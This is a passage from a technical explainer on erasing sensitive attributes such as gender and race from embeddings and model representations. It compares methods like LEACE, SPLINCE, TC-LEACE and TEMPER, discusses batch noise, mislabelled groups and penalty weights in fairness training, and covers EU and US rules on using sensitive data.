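If the two directions coincide, SPLINCE has no solution. The angle between them tends to shrink as S and Y become more closely associated, so SPLINCE's edit is most disruptive in the cases where LEACE loses most.

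The extra requirement often brings no benefit. Holstege and colleagues proved that a new linear classifier trained on the edited embeddings without *regularisation* (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after SPLINCE, LEACE or mean projection. The three sets of edited embeddings are invertible transformations of one another, so the classifier's weights can compensate for the difference. The choice of method matters if the new classifier is regularised, or if nobody retrains the layer that follows, as is usual with language models.

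Holstege and colleagues tested the second case on Llama models. The models completed sentences about professions, and the researchers measured how much a profession's gender stereotype (as with "plumber") and its factual gender (as with "waiter" and "waitress") each multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A multiplier of 1 means the feature has no effect.

| Llama 3 8B | Multiplier for stereotype | Multiplier for factual gender |
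|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.98 | 19.0 |
| Spectral attribute removal | 0.87 | 3.5 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.4 |

All three edits removed the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept the most factual information. But on Llama 2 7B it raised the factual multiplier from 15.7 to 24.3, so preserving the covariance does not preserve the model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues also report that the edit sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where it can distort the embeddings too much. Other methods also have trouble separating the two kinds of gender information. An edit in *Dual Debiasing* (2025) erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes in each of eleven layers, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

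### Readable again among people with the same label

In the earlier chest X-ray test by He and colleagues, the task is to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube. A tube appears in 39% of X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others, so any embedding useful for the diagnosis will reveal something about the tube. He and colleagues count as *conditional leakage* only what the embedding reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

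LEACE acts on the overall covariance, which combines the two:

Cov(Z, S) = (1 − q)·c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

Here q is the share of patients with a collapsed lung, and the subscripts 1 and 0 refer to those patients and the rest. Within each diagnosis, c is the covariance of Z with S, μ is the average embedding, and ρ is the share with a tube. The last term is the part of the covariance that comes from differences between the diagnoses. If the edit makes the total zero while the two diagnoses still have different average embeddings, the terms for c₀ and c₁ must cancel the last one, so at least one of them is not zero. Erasing S overall therefore leaves or creates a linear trace of S within a diagnosis.

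The same cancellation makes the diagnosis less accurate. To give patients with and without a tube the same average score, a linear detector has to score patients with tubes lower. Its AUROC for telling collapsed lungs with a tube from X-rays showing neither fell from 0.95 to 0.61 after the edit. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81.

He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which requires the embeddings to have zero covariance with S within each diagnosis. It uses the LEACE formula but removes up to two directions, one for c₀ and one for c₁. Fitting it requires both labels for the sample, but the finished edit can be applied to any embedding without either label. By design, it keeps whatever covariance with the tube results from the diagnosis.

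The medical test used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, and embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. All figures are AUROCs on patients whose data was not used to fit the edit.

| | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
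| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, the embedding still separates patients with a tube from those without one at 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. Comparing only the overall scores would miss this leakage, because the embedding reaches 0.804 for the tube while the diagnosis alone reaches 0.886. TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the performance that the linear classifier had lost, and leaked about as much as LEACE. The leakage estimates are uncertain because each test set contained only 34 X-rays with a tube and no collapsed lung.

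SPLINCE doesn't avoid the conflict, because it also makes the overall covariance zero. Retrained linear classifiers performed almost the same after SPLINCE as after LEACE, with differences of at most 0.009. Another published method, which subtracts from each embedding the part that the attribute predicts, made the attribute easier to recover. It raised a nonlinear attacker's AUROC within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with no edit. Part of what it subtracts comes from the diagnosis, so it introduces a new difference between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis.

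On the CelebA photographs, an attacker who knew the task label reached average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90 for the hidden attribute after LEACE, which is 91% to 97% of the unedited embeddings' advantage over chance. Most of this information was nonlinear, since a linear attacker with the same knowledge reached only 0.58 on one typical model. For the most strongly associated third of label pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the task loss that comes from comparing people across groups. It had no benefit for weakly associated pairs, and its average advantage over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

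### Face templates and nonlinear attackers

A designer could try to defeat nonlinear attackers by making Z fully independent of S, but this would not prevent conditional leakage. Suppose Y and S are independent fair coin flips, and Z is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Z is independent of S, yet anyone who knows Y can work out S from Z.

Öztürk and colleagues measured how much nonlinear erasure reduces accuracy when attackers don't have the label. They used face embeddings of 512 numbers, which a system compares to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They measured leakage as the accuracy of the strongest of four kinds of attacker, averaged over women and men so that guessing scores 50%. LEACE reduced a linear attacker's accuracy from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network still identified gender with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 95.8% before the edit.

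Some loss of identification accuracy is unavoidable, because an embedding that identifies a person exactly also determines that person's recorded gender and so cannot be independent of it.

Their own method, TEMPER, learns a linear map to fewer dimensions. The map starts from the directions in which the embeddings vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). It is then trained against an adversary, a small neural network that predicts gender, to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible. Another loss term keeps the embeddings of two photographs of the same person about as similar as they were before.

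The table shows the share of matching photographs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Each column is for a different maximum gender leakage. Without any edit, the share is 97.6% and the leakage is 96.0%.

| Method | At most 52.5% | At most 60% | At most 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| FaRM, a trained four-layer network | 76.7% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
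| PE-MIU, which shuffles blocks of the embedding | 64.7% | 87.9% | 94.6% |
| PCA alone, without gender labels | 5.1% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

LEACE, at 96.0%, is not in the table. TEMPER lost 15 points of matching accuracy when it hid gender almost completely, but only 3 points when leakage was 60%. Much of the reduction in leakage comes from shortening the embeddings. At 22 dimensions, PCA alone lowered leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, and training lowered it to 52.2%. Training achieved little beyond a certain length, and at 256 dimensions leakage stayed above 95% at every penalty weight.

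For ethnicity, with four groups and a chance level of 25%, TEMPER retained 79.6% matching accuracy at a leakage of at most 27.5%. That result did not fully hold against attackers trained on photographs from the test collection. At one less protective setting, these attackers reached 53.4% accuracy, compared with 36.2% for the original attackers. The measured strength of any nonlinear erasure depends on which attackers researchers try, whereas LEACE is proven to work against all linear attackers on the data used to fit it.

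Removing gender also made the rates of false matches more even. Before the edit, the system wrongly matched two different women almost twice as often as two different men. At the setting chosen to keep leakage below 60%, the two rates were nearly equal. But the system now missed more true matches for both sexes, with miss rates of 7.8% for women and 4.5% for men.

### Speaker embeddings

The same problem arises with voices, because a speaker's identity and gender affect many of the same features of the sound. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a network to recognise speakers without demographic labels, and a linear probe still identified gender from its embeddings with about 90% accuracy. They then trained the network against adversaries that predicted gender, age and accent.

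As the adversaries' weight rose from 1 to 5, the linear probe's accuracy for gender fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, and a nonlinear probe's fell from 77.7% to 70.0%. The AUROC for recognising speakers fell from 0.74 to 0.62. Accuracy for age hardly changed. About 80% of the speakers were men, so at a weight of 5 both probes did worse than always guessing "male", and their accuracy understates how much gender information remains. The results at lower weights are unreliable, because the published probe figures for gender at weights of 0.2 and 0.5 are identical to the baseline's validation and test figures.

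A second design split the embedding into a demographic part and a remainder, with a covariance penalty between them and adversaries on the remainder. Recognition from the remainder had an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.63, close to chance. Because the design combined several components, it is unclear how much of this loss came from the covariance penalty.

### Language models that screen job applicants

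Work on language models often aims for fairer decisions rather than a representation that hides S. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in signals of race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate almost eliminated bias in simple tests. When they added details such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

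Karvonen and Marks edited four openly available models as follows:

1. At each layer, average the internal representations of texts about each group, and take the difference.
2. Divide each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two group averages along u.
4. While the model reads an application, move its representation along u to that midpoint, at every word and in every layer.

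Dividing by the standard deviations only partially whitens the embeddings, because it ignores correlations between coordinates. The resulting u is usually not parallel to the difference in means, so the edit does not bring the covariance to exactly zero and the linear guardedness theorem does not apply.

The edit nonetheless cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The researchers found the directions in artificial examples, but they also worked on real CVs and when race could be inferred only from the name of a college. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Setting the component along u to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks wanted only to stop race and gender from influencing the decision, not to erase what the models know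 about either.

Later work suggests that removing the race and gender directions addresses only part of the problem. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that 29 models also favoured female and Black candidates across 177 occupations but penalised disabled candidates, a penalty that an edit for race and gender does not target. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) changed models' hiring decisions by steering them along a direction that represents expertise. The internal signals that influenced hiring differed by race and gender, even where the models' behaviour did not directly show it. Removing an explicit race direction may therefore leave group differences in how a model represents competence.

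### Editing compared with a training penalty

An edit such as LEACE requires one labelled sample of embeddings and no penalty weight, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Using a penalty requires control over training, but it lets the network learn other ways to predict Y, which is impossible when the embeddings are fixed.

On the data used to fit it, the edit leaks less to linear probes than a squared penalty does, because it makes the covariance exactly zero while the penalty usually leaves some. This advantage shrinks on new people. On CelebA, linear probes reached an AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.55 on photographs not used to fit the edit. He et al. show that this error on new data grows with the number of coordinates and shrinks with sample size.

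Comparing means alone does not protect against nonlinear probes in either approach. In the face experiments, the method most similar to a correlation penalty was PFRNet, which trains an autoencoder on finished embeddings and penalises differences between the groups' means and variances. Its leakage for gender was 93% at one penalty weight. At weights high enough to bring the leakage close to 50%, the system could match fewer than 0.1% of photographs of the same person. Penalties that compare whole distributions have done better when they could change the network itself, as in Colombo and colleagues' experiment on BERT. That experiment used different data and a different attacker, so it doesn't show which approach leaks less in general.

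A designer who controls training can also train with a penalty and then apply LEACE to remove whatever covariance remains. The edit then changes the embeddings less than it would without the penalty, because there is less to remove.

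## What does training with a penalty require?

Training with a penalty requires an estimate of the disparity between groups, made from a small batch of people and whatever group labels the designer has. The penalty acts on this estimate, so if the estimate is wrong, training corrects the wrong disparity.

### Noise in small batches

Suppose a batch has 256 people, 5% of them in the smaller group, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The batch then contains about 13 people from the smaller group and 243 from the larger. Even if both groups have exactly the same distribution of scores, the gap between their means in the batch has a standard deviation of

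0.2 · √(1/13 + 1/243) ≈ 0.057.

Chance alone therefore produces a gap of about 0.05 in a typical batch. These chance gaps go in both directions and cancel over many batches, but their squares do not. On average, the squared gap in a batch equals

(true gap)² + σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀,

where σ is a group's standard deviation and n is its number of people in the batch. The last two terms add up to 0.0032 here, as much as a true gap of 0.057 would contribute. Training can reduce them only by narrowing the spread of scores within a group, and nearly all of the 0.0032 comes from the smaller group. The penalty therefore pushes that group's scores towards a single value, which makes the model worse at telling its members apart.

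*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that, for a family of measures including MMD, a penalty computed from a sample is on average at least as large as the true one. For squared MMD, leaving out each person's similarity to themselves when averaging within a group corrects this bias. With a linear kernel, this correction subtracts an estimate of the two extra terms. The calculation needs at least two people from each group, so the method keeps adding people to a batch until it has them.

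In a test on a drug-use dataset with 1,413 training records, results with the uncorrected penalty varied widely with batch size, while the corrected penalty gave high accuracy and low unfairness at almost every size. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) reports a similar problem with another penalty, whose obvious small-batch version does not converge and can leave the trained model unfair.

Adding up the gradients from several small batches before each update does not solve this. *FairNVT* (2026) notes that it makes the updates less noisy, but each penalty is still computed from a single small batch, so the extra terms remain.

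### Balanced batches and running averages

A designer can instead draw half of each batch from each group. With 128 people from each, the standard deviation of the chance gap falls from 0.057 to 0.025. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on COMPAS in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They had found that models were less fair on new people than on their training data, especially when training records were few. Their upper bound on this difference is smallest when the groups are the same size. The table shows the parity gap on test data, in percentage points, for models trained on 2,500 records. The prejudice remover penalizes the mutual information between the prediction and S.

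| Penalty | Sex: ordinary batches | Sex: balanced | Race: ordinary batches | Race: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| HSIC | 9.8 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Prejudice remover | 13.6 | 12.6 | 15.1 | 14.2 |

Part of HSIC's improvement may simply come from a stronger penalty. HSIC contains the factor p²(1 − p)², where p is one group's share of the batch, so it is weaker when one group is small. About 81% of the people in COMPAS are men, so balancing the batches by sex makes the penalty about 2.6 times as strong at the same λ. The mean-gap penalty also improved, even though it has no such factor. The comparison measured only the parity gap, so it does not show how balancing affected accuracy.

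Balancing also changes the prediction loss, because a group that makes up 5% of the population now supplies half of the examples. To undo this, the designer can multiply the prediction loss by 0.1 for people in the smaller group and by 1.9 for everyone else, and leave the penalty unweighted.

A label-conditional penalty requires each batch to include people from each group with each label. If the smaller group makes up about 5% of the data and 11% of its members have a positive label, a random batch of 256 contains 1.4 such people on average, and about a quarter of batches contain none. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) avoids this by sampling each batch by label and group together.

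The other remedy is a running average. The method in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) needs the average loss over the whole dataset. It estimates this at each step by adding 99% of its previous estimate to 1% of the new batch's average.

A designer can treat a covariance the same way. The gradient of a squared covariance is 2 · Cov · (gradient of Cov). If Cov comes from the running average and its gradient from the current batch, their chance errors are almost unrelated, and the extra terms nearly disappear. With the 99% rule, the running average has about a fourteenth of the noise of a single batch, but it mostly reflects the last hundred or so batches, and the model has changed over that time.

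### Wrong group labels

Suppose the records wrongly place a share e₀ of group 0 in group 1, and a share e₁ of group 1 in group 0. Among people whose true group is S, the average recorded value is

e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) · S.

If the errors do not depend on Z among people in the same true group, this average is the same at every value of Z. The constant e₀ adds nothing to a covariance, so

Cov(Z, recorded S) = (1 − e₀ − e₁) · Cov(Z, S).

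The measured covariance is zero exactly when the true one is, unless e₀ + e₁ = 1, in which case the records contain no information about the group. A penalty that reaches zero on the recorded attribute therefore also protects the true one against linear probes. Until then, these errors make the penalty too weak. With 10% errors in each direction, the covariance shrinks to 80% of its true size and its square to 64%, so λ has to be about 1.6 times as large to compensate. With 30% errors in each direction, λ has to be about six times as large.

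The same errors can make an audit misleading. If 5% of people are in group 1 and the records are wrong 10% of the time in each direction, only about a third of the people recorded in group 1 belong there. A true parity gap of 10 points would then appear as about 3.

The formula fails if the errors depend on Z. Suppose the two groups are the same size and half of each has Z = 1 and half Z = 0, so the true covariance is zero. If 20% of the people in group 1 with Z = 1 are recorded as group 0, and everyone else is recorded correctly, the recorded means of Z are 0.44 for group 1 and 0.55 for group 0. Training to equalize the recorded means would then create a real difference between the groups. This is a risk whenever a model has guessed the labels. In the Twitter data that Elazar and Goldberg used, for example, the race labels came partly from the words in people's messages, which the representation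 also encodes.

### When nobody recorded the attribute

Some organisations have group labels for only a few people. Google's team, for example, trained and tested on the few users who had volunteered theirs. Organisations with no labels have to penalise correlation with a proxy for the group.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, penalise the covariance between the score and features related to S. Their method, FairRF, used age, relationship and marital status as stand-ins for sex on the Adult dataset. They prove that if a feature's correlation with S is r and its correlation with the score is zero, the score's correlation with S is at most √(1 − r²). This limit is loose, at 0.44 when r is 0.9 and 0.87 when r is 0.5.

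FairRF also learns a weight for each feature by minimising the total penalty. This gives the largest weights to the features that already have the smallest covariance with the score. An extra term stops all the weight from going to one feature.

Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, infer the sensitive attribute S before applying the penalty. Their method, FairWS, trains a variational autoencoder that splits each person's data into a part related to S and a remainder, then penalises the covariance between the score and the part related to S. On the Adult dataset, the inferred attribute separated men from women with an AUROC of 0.76.

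The table combines both sets of results on Adult. The gaps are differences in average score between men and women, in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap, everyone | Gap, high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.6% | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| Covariance penalty with recorded sex | 84.5% | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Deleting the three related features | 80.1% | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| FairRF | 83.2% | 6.6 | 2.5 |
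| FairRF with randomly chosen features | 83.0% | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| FairWS | 84.2% | 5.4 | 2.4 |

FairWS appears to do slightly better than the penalty with recorded sex, more likely because of tuning than because it infers sex. An inferred attribute cannot be a better guide to sex than sex itself, and each method has only one point on its trade-off curve. Sex is also easy to infer on Adult, because the relationship column includes "Husband" and "Wife". Randomly chosen features did better than carefully chosen ones at helping FairRF close the overall gap on Adult.

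The choice of features mattered more on COMPAS. FairRF reduced the racial gap from 17.1 points to 14.3, and accuracy fell by 2 points. With random features, the gap fell only to 16.1 and accuracy fell by 4.4 points. When the penalty used recorded race, the gap fell to 12.2 and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

Newer methods differ in whether they try to identify the group. Lin and Booth's 2026 method still estimates S from other features. *Grad2Fair* (2026), which works on graphs such as social networks, instead gives some examples more weight in training. The paper proves that this narrows the difference in average loss between a minority and a majority group if each training step is small enough and helps the minority more than the majority. Without group labels, a designer cannot check the second condition. Equal losses do not imply equal selection rates, so this method has a different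 aim from a covariance penalty.

If another organisation holds the attribute, the developer may not need to see it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*, propose this procedure:

1. The developer generates many random models and sends their predictions to the organisation that holds S.
2. That organisation calculates each model's covariance with S and replies with a list of the models whose covariance is below a set limit.
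3. The developer trains a weighted combination of the models on the list.

If several models each have zero covariance with S, a weighted combination of them does too. If each has a small covariance, the combination can have a larger one, depending on the number of models and the size of their weights. Hu and colleagues designed the exchange to keep S private, but the developer learns something from each reply about how S relates to predictions the developer can see. Enough replies might help a developer work out who is in which group.

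### Models that fit their training data perfectly

Large networks can fit every training example, and a penalty on error rates may then have no effect. If a network gives a score of 1 to every positive training example, the positives in both groups have identical scores and the penalty is zero, even if the groups' error rates on new people are very different.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested this with MinDiff, using an MMD penalty on the scores of people whose true label is positive. The networks predicted blond hair on CelebA, with sex as S. Only 6% of the blond people in the data are men, and unpenalised networks missed a far larger share of blond men than of blond women. In a small network, a penalty weight of 1.5 cut this gap from 49 points to 37 and raised the test error from 4.7% to 5.5%. In the largest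 network, the gap fell only from 43 points to 42, and the test error rose from 5.0% to 5.4%.

Veldanda and colleagues then tried ways to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. *Weight decay* penalises large weights. *Early stopping* ends training when the prediction loss on validation data stops improving. *Flooding* reverses the gradient of the prediction loss whenever that loss falls below a chosen level, so the loss never reaches zero. To compare networks at similar fairness, they set separate thresholds for men and women that kept the gap in missed positives to at most 10 points. The table shows the resulting test error.

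| Training | Small network | Medium network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.9% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| MMD penalty | 6.4% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Penalty and weak weight decay | 5.8% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Penalty and early stopping | 6.4% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Penalty and flooding | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

The comparison doesn't test early stopping or flooding without a penalty, so part of the gain may come from those methods rather than the fairness penalty. However, with early stopping, raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the largest network's error from 5.5% to 4.7%, which suggests that the penalty contributed. Smaller batches helped only networks that were barely large enough to fit the training data. On a second dataset, which places pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, early stopping and weight decay worked well, but flooding did little.

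A label-conditional covariance penalty on the score would vanish in the same way. A penalty on the representation might not, because people with identical scores can still have different representations. A demographic parity penalty does not vanish if base rates differ between groups, because a network that reproduces the training labels also reproduces that difference.

### Choosing the penalty weight

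A fixed λ does not correspond to any particular level of fairness. The gap it leaves depends on group sizes, the scale of Z and how strongly S and Y are related, so a value that suits one dataset may be far too weak or too strong for another. The alternative is to choose a target for the penalty and let training adjust λ, which then acts as a *multiplier*. After each step,

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (penalty − target)),

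where η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises while the penalty is above the target and falls when it is below. Giuliani and Lombardi used a rule of this kind to limit the HGR correlation.

Batch noise can make a target unreachable. In the earlier example, chance adds 0.0032 to the average squared gap. If the target is a gap of 2 points, or 0.0004 when squared, λ will keep rising even after the groups are equal, until the scores within each group have almost no spread left. A designer who uses a multiplier therefore needs a corrected estimate of the penalty or much larger batches.

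Meeting the target in every batch does not guarantee meeting it over the whole dataset either. Suppose a model accepts 80% of both groups in one batch and 20% of both in another. If the first batch has 90 people from group 1 and 10 from group 0, and the second has the reverse, the model accepts 74% of group 1 and 26% of group 0 overall. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) bounds the overall gap by the per-batch limit plus corrections for how much the groups' shares vary between batches, and these corrections are zero when the batches are balanced.

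The target also applies only to the training data. Giuliani and Lombardi's crime-rate models, for example, all exceeded their limit on validation data. It is safer to set a stricter target in training and measure the actual gap on validation data.

### May a developer use sensitive data to correct bias?

European data protection law restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, which include race, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A developer who penalises correlation with race therefore needs an exception to use the data, whereas one who penalises correlation with sex needs only an ordinary legal basis.

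The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened that exception by amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a replaces that provision and extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. These groups may use the data only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a does not require them to look for bias.

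The permission is exceptional and covers only what is strictly necessary. As the National Law Review reported, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for this limit in a joint opinion in January 2026. The developer must also meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to correct the bias.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security, such as pseudonymisation.
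- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why using the data was necessary.

The first condition may require a developer to explain why a stand-in for race would not be enough. The COMPAS results above would support that explanation, since the penalty closed more of the gap and lost less accuracy with recorded race than with a stand-in. Inferring race from other features may not avoid the rules, because the inferred values are also data about race. The deletion condition makes it harder to check a model later, when base rates may have changed.

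In the United States, by contrast, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include the monitoring of home loans and lenders' tests of their own compliance. For other loans, lenders and regulators have often estimated race from surname and neighbourhood. Neighbourhood is also related to income and credit history, so the errors in these estimates probably depend on features that a lending model uses. If so, the (1 − e₀ − e₁) formula does not hold, and zero covariance with estimated race does not ensure zero covariance with actual race.
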